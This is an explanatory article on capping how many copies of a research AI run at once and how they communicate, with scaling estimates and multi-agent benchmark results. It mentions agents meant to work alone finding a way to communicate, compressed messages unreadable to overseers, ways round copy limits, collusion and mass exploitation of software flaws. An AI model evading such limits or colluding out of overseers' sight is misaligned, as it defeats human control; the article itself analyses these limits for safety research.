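# Limiting how many copies of a research AI run at once and how they communicate

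## What does it mean to limit copies and their messages?

A developer that has trained an AI model can run one copy of it or many thousands, and can let the copies exchange messages or keep them apart. Limiting the number of copies and their messages is a possible safety measure for models that do research with little human help. The main case is alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes handing a growing share of this research to AI agents as a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A group of agents able to do that work might also be able to do serious damage, and the developer can directly control the group's size and how its members communicate.

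### Copies, agents and shared weights

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called its weights. The developer sets the weights once, through expensive training, and can then load them onto more computers or have one computer serve many sessions at a time. Each running session is an instance, or copy, of the model.

All instances share the same weights, but each has its own context, which consists of the instructions, documents and earlier output it can read at that moment. One instance's findings stay in its context unless a channel carries them to another. A channel is anything that can carry information between instances, such as a messaging tool or a file that both can edit, whether or not the developer planned it. Isolation means running instances with no channel between them.

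Copies of one model should work well together because they share the same weights. A forum post, *we are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, argues that they will probably collaborate better than people do, since any further training can apply to all of them and each can understand text that another produces. But any flaw in the weights is also present in every copy.

An agent is an instance that uses tools over many steps, for example to run code or search the web. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents, which product manuals usually call subagents. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) explains why developers want such groups. Parallel instances can try several approaches to a hard problem and finish separable tasks sooner, and no single context has to hold the material for every subtask. The main drawback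 is cost, which depends on how many tokens (short pieces of text) the models read and write. Anthropic's multi-agent research tool used 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent.

OpenAI's coding tool Codex keeps at most six agents open by default, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes tens to hundreds of agents working in one session. Davenport's *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026) mentions larger groups, with about 10,000 OpenAI agents on one mathematics problem and 1,200 agents in the July 2026 incident in which agents meant to work alone found a way to communicate.

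### What a limit can count

A limit of "no more than 100 copies" could apply to the copies running at one moment or to the total over a whole project. *Ingest*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation, gives both kinds of limit for the company's workflows: 16 agents at once and 1,000 in total per run. The first is a concurrency cap, a limit on how many instances may run at the same time, so new agents can start as others finish.

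A developer can also limit how long agents run, either individually or in total across the group. OpenAI's Codex stops each worker in a batch job after 30 minutes unless the user changes the setting. Hours are a loose measure of work because a faster chip lets the same agent read and write more in an hour. A token budget avoids that problem. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets*, gives an example that allows six agents at once but only 50,000 tokens for the whole task. When the tokens run out, the parent agent has to write up whatever its helpers completed.

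Delegation needs its own limit. If every agent could start six helpers, three levels of delegation would put 258 agents (6 + 36 + 216) below the first. By default, Codex lets only the main agent start helpers. OpenAI warns that deeper nesting can turn a broad instruction into repeated rounds of new agents, and that the cap on open agents does not remove this risk.

A group's communication topology, meaning who can send messages to whom, is separate from these settings. Anthropic treats whether workers need to communicate as a different design choice from who coordinates them and whether they edit the same files. Current products use different topologies. In Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, ordinary subagents report to the agent that started them, while an "agent team" of longer-running peers works from a shared task list. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* gives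 its agents a common message board. A developer can also restrict how much a link carries, for instance by allowing only a yes or no instead of free text.

Some limits are only advisory. Anthropic lets users choose a size guideline for a workflow, but a prompt that calls for a larger group overrides it. A warning appears when a workflow schedules more than 25 agents or is on track to use more than 1.5 million tokens, but the run continues. A setting called ultracode turns off both that warning and the session's cap on concurrent subagents that Claude starts directly, though the hard caps on agents per workflow still apply.

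### One thousand agent-hours

Suppose a developer has 1,000 agent-hours to spend on a research problem. It could spend them in very different ways.

| Arrangement | Time on the clock | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent for 1,000 hours | About six weeks | One line of work, up to 1,000 hours long | No other agent to write to |
| Ten agents for 100 hours | About four days | Ten separate attempts of up to 100 hours | 45 possible pairs of correspondents |
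| 1,000 agents for one hour | One hour | 1,000 separate attempts of up to one hour | 499,500 possible pairs of correspondents |

A ceiling of 1,000 agent-hours permits every arrangement in the table. A rule that no agent may run for more than an hour permits only the last one, the largest group. A concurrency cap of ten rules that group out, but the developer could run the same 1,000 one-hour jobs ten at a time and have all the results after 100 hours. The cap would slow the work without reducing the amount, which still helps safety because staff would have four days to notice trouble and stop the run.

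Without messages, 1,000 agents can test 1,000 ideas, but none can build on what another has learned. Messages let them share results, so an agent that hits a dead end can warn the rest. Even then, a group that works for one hour cannot complete an experiment that takes five, or a long chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before, while a single agent that runs for long enough can do both.

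Communication also uses tokens. If each agent posts one 500-token note and every other agent reads it, a group of ten reads 45,000 tokens in total and a group of 1,000 reads about 500 million. A token budget that counts reading as well as writing would restrain open discussion in a large group, even with no rule about messages. Sending all messages through one orchestrator in the group of 1,000 cuts the number of links between agents from 499,500 to 999, but the orchestrator then has to handle all the traffic.

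The developer could also comply with a concurrency cap of one by running the 1,000 one-hour sessions one after another, with each session leaving notes in a file for the next. The sessions would still communicate through the file, and together they can sustain a line of work 1,000 hours long. A limit on copies that doesn't cover stored files wouldn't prevent this.

### The aim, and why one agent may be the wrong test

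A limit is meant to keep a group of copies useful for alignment research while holding its collective capability, or what it can achieve within a given time and budget, below the level at which it could do catastrophic harm. For a fixed model, budget and set of communication channels, let U be the smallest number of copies that does useful research and D the smallest number that could cause a catastrophe. A cap can work only if U is less than D, and it should then be at least U and less than D. Both numbers are probably lower for a more capable model, so a cap that suited last year's model may be too high for its successor.

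There are good reasons to run many copies of a research AI. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* describes a future in which very large numbers of AI systems can advance capabilities while safety research waits for slow and scarce human researchers. If alignment needs a lot of labour quickly, people may be unable to supply it. Running many copies can also be part of the safety plan. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?*, a forum post about OpenAI's former plan to build an automated alignment researcher, suggests keeping the system at human level and running many copies of it, since a superintelligent system could be much harder to align. It quotes Jan Leike, who then led alignment at OpenAI, on solving the problem for a system as smart as its makers, "and then you run that a lot". A tight cap on copies would remove much of this plan's appeal.

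*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that even agents that don't intend sabotage could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, because much alignment work lacks clear standards for checking it. A cap on copies would not correct these errors. At most, it would reduce the amount of work people have to check. Copies with the same weights may also make the same mistakes, so agreement among 100 of them could be weaker evidence than agreement among 100 people.

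The choice of scale also matters for testing. A commenter under *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* guesses that one human-level system might find an important zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the program's maker, every couple of months. If that is right and finds come at random at a steady rate, a developer who tests a single agent for a week has about a 90% chance of seeing it find nothing, and might record the model as unable to find zero-days. A thousand equally capable agents would make about 115 finds in the same week, even without cooperating.

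The figure of 115 is an upper estimate, since copies with the same weights will tend to look in the same places and find the same flaws. Communication could raise or lower the total, and a single-agent test doesn't measure its effect. Agents could divide the programs among themselves to avoid duplication, or they could all follow the same mistaken lead.

### Is the group the thing to worry about?

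Richard Ngo's *AGIs as collectives* (2020) is an early case for reasoning about the whole population of copies. Ngo argues that a developer that trains one artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad, human-like intellectual ability, will have strong incentives to copy it and, if the work involves new knowledge, to put the copies in contact. The result may be best understood as one "collective AGI". He compares this to human history, where the threat to chimpanzees came from millions of humans whose shared culture made the group far more capable than any member, rather than from a single clever human.

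In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo compares a group of AGIs with a single AGI that can do the same amount of intellectual work. He finds considerations on both sides and does not conclude that the group is more dangerous. Its members need a common language, which people may be able to read, and less bandwidth between them might make the group easier to interpret. Members with different goals may also work against one another, making the group less goal-directed. On the other hand, a group can reorganise how it works, and competition inside it could lead it towards dangerous behaviour. It may also be hard to retrain, because the trainer cannot easily tell which member deserves credit for a joint result. Ngo thinks that whether a group is more dangerous depends mainly on how developers train its members.

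This comparison holds total capability fixed, whereas a cap on copies raises the question of how much capability and danger the next copy adds. Ngo's essay explains why that question should be asked about the group as a whole, but does not answer it.

Donald Hobson, replying to Ngo, doubted that there is a clear line between one AI and many. He listed degrees of sameness, from identical copies, through copies with different memories, to systems with different designs and training. A rule limiting copies has to say how different two systems must be before they no longer count as copies. Otherwise a developer or an orchestrator could slightly retrain some instances and call them a different model. Hobson also questioned whether limiting bandwidth would help, because agents with little room for messages would have reason to compress them, and well-compressed text looks like noise to anyone who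 doesn't know how to decompress it.

The disagreement about numbers is sharper in the comments on *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?*. One commenter argues that a developer could safely run a single human-level researcher at human speed without understanding how it works, but could not safely run many of them at many times that speed. In this commenter's view, thousands of fast systems could read through public code and break into almost anything. Knowing that each part is harmless would not help much, because it would not show what the whole system might come to pursue. The commenter adds that a developer that wants only one human-level researcher can hire a person.

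The reply is that running more copies gets more work done without making the work much better. Its example is GPT-4, which OpenAI produced by training a new model, and which was more capable and more dangerous than ten copies of its predecessor GPT-3. Companies, similarly, achieve more than individuals without being superintelligent. On this view, the model itself is what needs watching, and a task that several modest AIs can solve together is probably safer with them than with one highly capable AI.

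The two sides are partly talking about different harms. Searching millions of files for flaws mostly takes volume, and the reply concedes that copies supply it. The reply is more convincing about harms that depend on an idea no single copy could reach. The GPT-3 comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because ten copies of a model that could barely use tools are a poor guide to thousands of agents that can run code and read one another's results.

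In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) defends the sceptical position. He argues that additional agents mainly add speed, and that their benefit on harder problems shrinks quickly and may level off. He accepts that the data are more limited than he would like and that the pattern may change. Even if he is right, a fast group of ordinary ability is what the first commenter feared. Davenport, who writes about technology in business, wants large groups outlawed because people cannot follow what so many agents are doing. He puts the manageable number at perhaps fewer than ten.

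The forum exchange ends with a question neither side had addressed: why would a cluster of human-level minds start cooperating with each other? When an orchestrator assigns the work, the developer has arranged the cooperation. The question matters more for collusion, which is cooperation towards an end the operators have not approved. The danger of collusion depends on what the copies are inclined to do as well as how many there are, and a test of capability alone would not reveal it.

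## How much more can many copies do than one?

### Copies that never communicate

The simplest way to use many copies is to give each the same problem and keep them apart. Suppose each copy solves the problem with probability p, and so fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all N copies fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

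If each copy independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6% with ten copies, 63% with 100, and more than 99.99% with 1,000. This chance grows almost in proportion to the number of copies when it is low, but extra copies add little once it is high.

The effect of a cap therefore depends on how hard the task is. Cutting 1,000 copies to 100 lowers the chance of success on this problem from near certainty to 63%. If each copy had only one chance in 10,000, the same cut would lower the group's chance from 9.5% to 1.0%, almost a tenfold reduction. A cap on isolated copies gives the most protection against acts that a single copy would very rarely manage.

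The gain from extra copies is usually smaller than the formula suggests, because copies of one model tend to fail on the same problems. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of problems on the first try. If it has a 20% chance on every problem, ten copies will solve 89% of them. If it has a 40% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest, ten copies will solve just under 50%. If it always solves one problem in five and never solves the others, ten copies will still solve only 20%. For a given average success rate, any spread in difficulty between problems makes extra copies less useful.

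The developer also has to recognise a right answer among the N it receives. If it does so with probability s when at least one is right, its chance of success is s × [1 − (1 − p)^N]. A proof checker or a thorough set of software tests brings s close to 1. A developer with no way to judge the answers can only pick one at random, so its chance of success is only p, however many copies it runs.

Taking a vote helps only if the right answer is the most common one. If each copy has a 40% chance of giving the right answer and a 60% chance of giving one particular wrong answer, a vote among 101 copies picks the right answer about 2% of the time, compared with 40% for a single copy. Some groups use a judge instead. When Anthropic set 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, it asked them to review one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported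 flaw was new and valid.

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, tested how much isolated copies gain in practice. They ran eight copies of their model separately on each task, then had the same model read all eight attempts and submit one. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks for an agent working at a computer's command line, one copy scored 48.3% and the eight copies scored 49.4%. The formula would give more than 99% if every task were equally hard and the model always chose a correct attempt when there was one. The gain was larger on a test of finding obscure facts by searching, where the score rose from 19.3% to 35.8%, but the formula would give 82%. On a set of hard software repairs, the score fell slightly, from 27.5% to 25.5%. The copies may have failed on the same tasks, or the model may have passed over correct attempts, and these scores don't show how much each contributed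 to the shortfall.

### The power law

Copies that work together can divide a problem instead of each attempting all of it. A common model of their combined output is a power law, in which output is proportional to N^λ, where N is the number of copies. If λ is 1, doubling the number of copies doubles the output. If λ is 0.5, doubling the output takes four times as many copies, and if λ is 0, extra copies add nothing.

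The exponent is the "stepping on toes" parameter from the economics of research. Doubling the number of researchers in a field usually yields less than twice the discoveries, because some of them duplicate others' work and large groups are harder to coordinate.

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the idea to groups of AI agents, or swarms, in a 2026 post called *Swarm Scaling*, which Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 475*. Ord treats a swarm as one more way to use computing power on a problem after training. In his example, four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to perform equally well. Each therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, and because the four ran in parallel, they could in theory finish in about half the time.

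That example implies a λ of 0.5, because four agents were worth two (4^0.5 = 2). Ord estimates more generally that multiplying the number of agents by ten is worth as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. Since 10^0.48 is 3 and 10^0.70 is 5, λ lies between roughly 0.5 and 0.7. The average value per agent therefore keeps falling as the group grows.

| Copies | Output if λ = 0.5 (one copy = 1) | Output if λ = 0.7 (one copy = 1) |
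|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 126 |

The same arithmetic applies to a developer considering a cap. Cutting 1,000 copies to 100 reduces computing power to a tenth, but output falls only to between a fifth and a third of what it was. A cap therefore reduces useful research less than it first appears to, but it also protects less, since any harmful work the copies could do together shrinks by the same modest factor. To cut output tenfold, the developer would have to go from 1,000 copies to about 37 if λ is 0.7, or to ten if λ is 0.5.

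If a group of N copies works N^λ times as fast as one copy, it finishes the same job in 1/N^λ of the time but uses N^(1−λ) times as many tokens. A hundred copies would work 10 to 25 times as fast as one and use four to ten times as many tokens. For a fixed number of tokens, one copy working for a long time would achieve the most, provided it could keep making progress for that long.

In Ord's estimate, "output" means the number of tokens a single agent would need to produce an equally good result. Test scores usually rise much more slowly than token use, so a fivefold gain in output may add only a few points to a score. The estimate is also uncertain for large groups, because most of the controlled evidence comes from small teams and λ may not stay constant over thousands of copies.

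Ord had hoped to find a lower λ. He thinks the actual value makes an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster) more likely. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects the returns could rise further as developers learn to make agents coordinate productively.

### Which tasks gain and which lose

A single exponent hides large differences between tasks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with teams on six kinds of work: web browsing, financial analysis, planning in a game, office tasks, software repair and command-line tasks. It tested 260 configurations using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and kept the tools, prompts and total computing budget the same so that differences in score would come from how the agents were organised.

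The teams took four forms. In an independent team, the agents worked alone and the system combined their results at the end. A centralised team had an orchestrator, a decentralised team let its agents write to one another, and a hybrid team had both features.

The largest gain over a single agent was 80.8%, by centralised teams on financial analysis. The gain is relative, so it would raise a score of 40 to about 72. An analyst's question often splits into parts that different agents can work on at the same time. Decentralised teams gained 9.2% on web browsing. At planning, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%, and independent teams did worst. Each step of a plan depends on the ones before it, and dividing the budget left each agent with too little to reason through the whole sequence. Splitting up jobs that needed many tools, such as office tasks with 16, also tended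 to worsen results.

Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to lower performance on tasks where a single agent already scored above about 45%. There was little left to gain, and coordination still took effort. By the researchers' measure, errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose agents worked independently and 4.4-fold in centralised teams, where an orchestrator could catch mistakes before they reached the final answer. Isolating copies therefore makes their results less reliable unless something else checks them.

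These patterns are a better guide to how to organize a team than to how much the team will gain. The statistical model that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results explains only about 37% of the variation in performance on data not used to fit it, but it identified the best arrangement in 87% of held-out cases.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, varied only the number of agents. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, so the study directly tested the effect of adding copies. One to eight agents discussed a question for three rounds, each reading everything the others had written so far, and then the first agent gave the answer. With the larger models, which had 70 and 72 billion weights, adding agents usually improved results up to some number and then made them worse. The small models, with seven or eight billion, got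 no consistent benefit from working in a team. The decline was worst in logical subjects, where the accuracy of one of the larger models fell by 27 percentage points between one agent and eight.

More agents also meant more text to read, so long inputs rather than teamwork might have caused the decline. Li and colleagues checked this by adding neutral filler so that every team read the same amount, and the pattern remained. In abstract algebra, accuracy rose from 61% with two agents to 73% with four, then fell to 65% with eight.

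The samples are small, though. Li and colleagues used 17 questions per subject and ran each three times, so the fall from 73% to 65% is a difference of four answers out of 51. The models, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, date from 2024. The result is good evidence that putting more agents into one open discussion can make their answers worse, but much weaker evidence about how many current agents can work well together when they divide a task.

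### Newer models in small teams

In tests reported in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic measured time as well as scores. To keep busy servers from distorting the comparison, it calculated the time from the number of tokens each agent read and wrote, at fixed speeds, and added the time the agent's tools took to run.

On BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate facts on the web, a single agent limited to ten million tokens scored 84.3%. A team of five agents, each limited to one million tokens, scored 85.4% in 20% of the time. An orchestrator that sent out subagents and waited for all of them to return did best, at 88.5%.

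All these scores are far above the 45% at which Kim and colleagues saw teams begin to lose to single agents. The most likely reason is that Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same amount of computing power, whereas Anthropic let the orchestrator use as many tokens as it needed. A developer willing to pay for more tokens can get further with a team than the 45% figure would lead one to expect.

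The speed-up depended on how hard the question was. Anthropic ranked the questions by how often its earlier models had answered them correctly. On the easiest, the team of five was no faster than one agent. On those that earlier models got right less than half the time, the team was typically about three times as fast. A developer that timed a team only on easy questions would therefore underestimate how much extra copies help on hard ones.

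Anthropic also ran teams on ProgramBench, in which agents receive a finished program and its documentation and have to write a working copy from scratch. A team of three reached a score of 0.6 about 1.8 times as fast as a single agent, but late in the run the single agent caught up and they all levelled off at about the same score.

These speed-ups are close to Ord's estimate. Three agents that work 1.8 times as fast as one give a λ of 0.53, and five that work three times as fast give 0.68. The fivefold saving across the whole of BrowseComp would imply a λ of 1, or no loss, but that figure is less reliable because the single agent could use ten times as many tokens as any member of the team, and its longest runs dominate the average.

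### A model trained to work in a team

Developers can also train a model for teamwork. Zarov and colleagues, at the company General Reasoning, did this with Avalon-M1-Mini, a model with 120 billion weights. One agent acts as chief executive. It reads the task, plans an organisation and hires up to eight specialists, each with a written role such as data engineer. All the agents are copies of the same model. They exchange messages on a board similar to an office chat program and keep their work in shared files.

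During training, every agent in a team received the same reward, based on the team's overall result. Each attempt had a time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five. The limit gave the agents a reason to work in parallel, because a team that divided its work well could earn a higher reward before time ran out. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 tests rose from 46.3% to 51.8%.

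The table below gives scores on some of these tests. "Long single run" is the token-matched comparison, in which one agent and a team may each produce the same total amount of text. Zarov and colleagues made the single agent write as much as the team with eight specialists before submitting an answer. "Eight isolated" is the comparison with eight separate attempts, one of which is chosen.

| Test | One agent | Two specialists | Four specialists | Eight specialists | Long single run | Eight isolated |
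|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs (IMO-ProofBench-Advanced) | 23.8% | 43.7% | 45.2% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4% | 30.3% | 34.2% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| Searching for facts (BrowseComp-Internal) | 19.3% | 29.3% | 28.7% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| Research reports (DRACO-Internal) | 50.5% | 55.2% | 56.2% | 57.4% | 56.0% | 50.4% |
| Hard software repairs (SWE-Bench Pro V2) | 27.5% | 35.3% | 29.4% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% |
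| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 48.3% | 46.1% | 47.2% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| 12-hour research and engineering (EdgeBench) | 18.5% | 19.2% | 19.9% | 18.1% | not run | not run |

The largest team did better than an ordinary single agent on 12 of 16 tests, by an average of 3.6 points. A single agent allowed to write as much as the team recovered about four fifths of the team's gain on the 11 tests where the team had been ahead. The eight isolated copies averaged less than a point below the team across 14 tests.

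In 2025, Anthropic's multi-agent research tool beat a single agent by 90.2% on one of the company's own tests. This seemed to show a large benefit from teams, but Epoch AI attributes many such gains to the extra tokens that teams use.

Some differences remained even with equal tokens. The team of eight specialists stayed ahead by 7.3 points on searching and by 4.0 on professional work, both of which are easy to divide. The long single run was ahead by 5.9 points on hard software repairs. The best team was often small. Two specialists achieved most of the gain on searching, and four did better than eight on Olympiad proofs. In long tasks, a team of eight specialists spent about 30% of its working time coordinating.

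The team's clearest advantage was speed. Zarov and colleagues calculated the time taken much as Anthropic had. The long single run took about three times as long as the team to reach a similar average score. It took 132 minutes against the team's 48 for an Olympiad proof, and 187 against 46 for a hard software repair. The isolated copies took about 1.8 times as long as the team, because the model had to wait for the slowest of the eight to finish and then read all the attempts before choosing one. If all nine agents were in use, a threefold speed-up gives a λ of 0.5, at the low end of Ord's range.

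Another experiment gave one agent and a team the same amount of time. The design follows a test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a later model. Both had 3, 5, 10 or 20 minutes to research a report, and then the single agent or the team's chief executive had unlimited time to write it. The team's reports were worse at three minutes, when planning and hiring used up much of its time, but better at the longer limits.

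In EdgeBench, Zarov and colleagues gave the agents much longer, up to 12 hours per run. They ran 49 open-ended research and engineering tasks four times at each team size and tracked the best result so far throughout each run. The single agent led at first. The teams of two and four specialists overtook it after about 0.4 hours and stayed ahead, but finished with a lead of less than two points. The team of eight specialists finished slightly behind the single agent. Long, open-ended tasks should have revealed any ability of larger groups to reach results that one agent never could, but at this scale there is little sign of it.

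Zarov and colleagues also measured how many lines of code the teams wrote during training. The total grew as N^0.41, where N is the number of specialists. The exponent was 0.31 for tasks with a fixed specification and 0.66 for open-ended tasks, where many approaches could work. On these figures, eight specialists wrote about 1.9 times as much code as one on a fixed task and 3.9 times as much on an open-ended one. But lines of code are a poor measure of useful work. And because N leaves out the chief executive, output that grew exactly in proportion to the whole team would show an exponent of only about 0.73, rather than 1. The difference between the two kinds of task is more informative than either exponent, because it suggests that copies get in each other's way less when there are more directions to explore.

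The training itself probably contributed to these gains. When Zarov and colleagues put two other models into the same kind of team, their scores averaged 2.7 and 5.2 points lower than with one agent. One of them, Nemotron 3 Super, started from the same base model as Avalon-M1-Mini. The researchers caution that the other models may have struggled with unfamiliar tools rather than with cooperation. Either way, a model that performs poorly in a team today may do better after further training. A developer that set a cap by testing an untrained team could find the cap too high a few months later.

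### Capability or speed?

In the controlled tests, running more copies mainly saves time. A team usually reaches a given score sooner than one agent but uses more tokens, and one agent with enough time and tokens usually gets close to the same score. Copies also add some capability, mostly on work that splits into parts, such as searching or financial analysis. They can reduce capability on planning and other work where each step depends on the last.

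Naam and Ord seem to disagree about how much this matters because they measure different things. Ord's λ describes how much single-agent work a group can replace, and he finds it worryingly high. Naam looks at whether groups solve harder problems, and finds gains far below those that forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume. They can both be right, since a group may do one agent's week of work in a day and still fail on a problem that one agent could not solve in a year.

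The distinction between speed and capability matters less for safety when there is a deadline. With a λ of 0.5 to 0.7, 1,000 copies would do in one hour what a single copy does in 32 to 126 hours, or roughly one to five days. If staff review the logs every evening, a single copy attempting something harmful would probably still be working when they looked, but 1,000 copies could have finished. Similarly, if a software company needs two days to repair a flaw, 1,000 copies could exploit it before the repair, while a single copy might be too slow.

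Groups of thousands of agents are far larger than any in these tests. The teams in Anthropic's fixed-size tests had at most five members, those of Li and colleagues had eight, and those of Zarov and colleagues had nine. OpenAI's group of about 10,000 agents produced the final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof is a reason to take large groups seriously, but it cannot show how much the number of agents contributed. Measuring that would require comparing the group with a much smaller one, or a single agent, using the same number of tokens.

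## How much of the gain comes from letting copies talk?

Zarov and colleagues found that eight isolated copies of Avalon-M1-Mini scored nearly as well on average as a team that exchanged messages, but each setup did much better than the other on some tasks. The team was well ahead on professional work and research reports, where agents have to divide a job or combine what they find. The isolated copies led on searching for facts, where one of the eight often found the answer, and on command-line tasks, mainly because the team did worse there than a single agent.

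### What messages do for a team

Agents that exchange messages can divide a job and avoid doing the same part twice. In one of Zarov and colleagues' tasks, a team of agents had to write a chess program. Partway through, the lead engineer reported that the program passed 1,150 of 1,270 tests and listed which teammate was working on each group of remaining failures. Isolated copies would each have had to fix all the failures themselves.

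Agents also use messages to pass on discoveries. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave teams of ten agents 12 hours to improve a solution that a program could score. All the agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model. Team members worked in separate sandboxes but could post notes on a shared forum and read each other's. The teams had no manager or set roles. On a machine-learning task, the teams' best solutions averaged 79.0 out of 100, while the best of ten isolated agents averaged 69.1. Both groups had the same number of agents and amount of time, so the difference must come from what the agents shared. Teams outperformed the best of the isolated agents on eight of 12 tasks.

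Agents can check one another's work too. During Avalon-M1-Mini's training, the share of teams that carried out at least one peer review rose from 40% to 67%. In a task to design an optical component, one agent reported a design with a score of 0.168. A second agent recalculated all 30 test cases and got 0.0015. The first agent then found a bug in its script.

The same channels can spread mistakes. In a chemistry task, one agent wrongly told a teammate that it had misread a molecule. The teammate noticed the mistake and explained it, but an agent that accepted the correction would have carried the error into the rest of its work.

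### The cost in time

If every agent can write to every other, the group forms a full mesh. Each of the n agents has n − 1 partners, and each link joins two agents, so there are n(n − 1)/2 links. In a tree, every agent except the one at the top reports to exactly one other, so there are n − 1 links.

| Agents | Links in a full mesh | Links in a tree |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 9 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99 |
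| 1,000 | 499,500 | 999 |

In a simple model by Zarov and colleagues, each link takes up a fraction c of the working time of each agent it connects. In a full mesh, every agent spends c(n − 1) of its time coordinating. A tree has only n − 1 links, each shared by two agents, so the average agent spends 2c(n − 1)/n of its time coordinating.

Suppose each link takes 2% of an agent's time, so c = 0.02. In a mesh of 51 agents, each agent has 50 links, which leave it no time for work. In a tree of 51 agents, links take 3.9% of an agent's time on average, and that average stays below 4% however large the tree grows.

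The orchestrator's load can be far above the average, though. If 50 agents all report to one orchestrator, it has 50 links and spends all its time on messages, just as it would in the mesh. Adding a middle layer of five leads, who each supervise nine workers, cuts the orchestrator's coordination time to 10%. Each lead then spends 20% of its time coordinating and each worker 2%.

Avalon-M1-Mini's teams developed something similar during training. In software tasks, lead engineers' share of the specialists hired rose from about 1% to 11%. Coordination made up only 6.5% of a lead's actions, compared with 31% of other specialists' actions. The other specialists mostly kept up by reading the lead's work.

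On long software and betting tasks, teams spent 12% of their working time coordinating with one specialist, 27% with four and 30% with eight. The tree formula fits these figures well, with c at about 0.16, and the mesh formula fits worse than a flat line. But the teams were not really trees, because specialists also dealt with one another. This rose to about 12% of their time in the larger teams, while dealing with the chief executive never took more than about 3%. The fit also depends on counting the use of shared files as coordination. The largest team had only nine agents, so we can't tell from these figures whether the share of time spent coordinating would level off in a group of 1,000.

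Public communication grew much faster than private communication as specialists were added. Going from one specialist to eight multiplied the text in shared channels by about 25 (growing as N^1.55, where N is the number of specialists) and the text of direct messages by about five (N^0.78). Agents also read one another's work logs about 49 times as often (N^1.87).

Zarov and colleagues compared attempts at the same task to see how much coordination went with the best results. Teams of two to four specialists did best when they spent 5% to 15% of their time coordinating, and teams of five to eight did best at 15% to 20%. Teams that barely coordinated scored below average, as did those that spent more than 40% of their time coordinating. These effects are small, and hard problems may cause more discussion, so the low scores of the teams that talked most may not be entirely due to talking.

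### Which agents need to hear from which

Some tasks need every agent to have the same information. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) placed 4, 8, 16, 50 or 100 agents in different networks and let each one exchange messages only with its direct neighbours. In the consensus task, all the agents had to settle on the same answer. The agents in each network had enough rounds of messages for information to cross it twice.

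Only the full mesh reached agreement consistently, and it took three rounds at every size. With 100 agents, it used 2.6 million tokens on this task, while three sparser networks used between 5.7 and 18.3 million and still failed to agree. The mesh used fewer tokens because it needed far fewer rounds, even though it sends far more messages in each one.

Sparse networks did well when agents only had to coordinate with their neighbours. In one task, each agent had to choose a different colour from those next to it, and two of the sparse networks scored 97% and 98% with 100 agents. In another local task, where 50 agents had to form pairs, the mesh scored 24% and one of the sparse networks scored 68%, although the mesh also had fewer rounds. Orogat and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the pattern across sizes is more reliable than any single score.

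Research rarely requires 100 agents to agree on one answer. In *Scaling LLM Agents for Materials Design through Hierarchical Collective Reasoning* (Choi and Jung, 2026), 100 agents proposed new crystal structures made of aluminium, copper and magnesium. Two groups started from the same 100 initial reports and held two rounds of discussion. Agents in one group shared reports only within pods of five, while each agent in the other group read all 99 other reports.

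In pods, each report went to four readers, for a total of 100 × 4 × 2 = 800 deliveries. Full debate needed 100 × 99 × 2 = 19,800. The debate used 55.4 million tokens and the pods used 2.5 million. Nearly all of the difference was reading, since the agents wrote about the same amount in both groups.

The pods also led to more usable results, with 18 distinct structures that calculations predicted to be stable, compared with five after the full debate. This isn't a fair test of the discussions alone, because ten agents with scientific tools then developed the pods' ideas, while the full debate passed everything to a single agent. The saving in tokens is solid evidence for small groups, but the difference in results could come from the ten agents.

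Choi and Jung also varied the total number of agents. The average number of new, stable structures per chemical system rose from 3.3 with ten agents to 8.0 with 100, but only to 8.3 with 200. The rise from ten to 100 implies a λ of about 0.38, below Ord's range.

Wang and colleagues compared group sizes more directly, by dividing 100 agents into teams of different sizes and keeping the best team's result. Ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where they tried both. The single team got worse on all four tasks as it grew from 64 to 100 agents, and on two of them the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents working alone.

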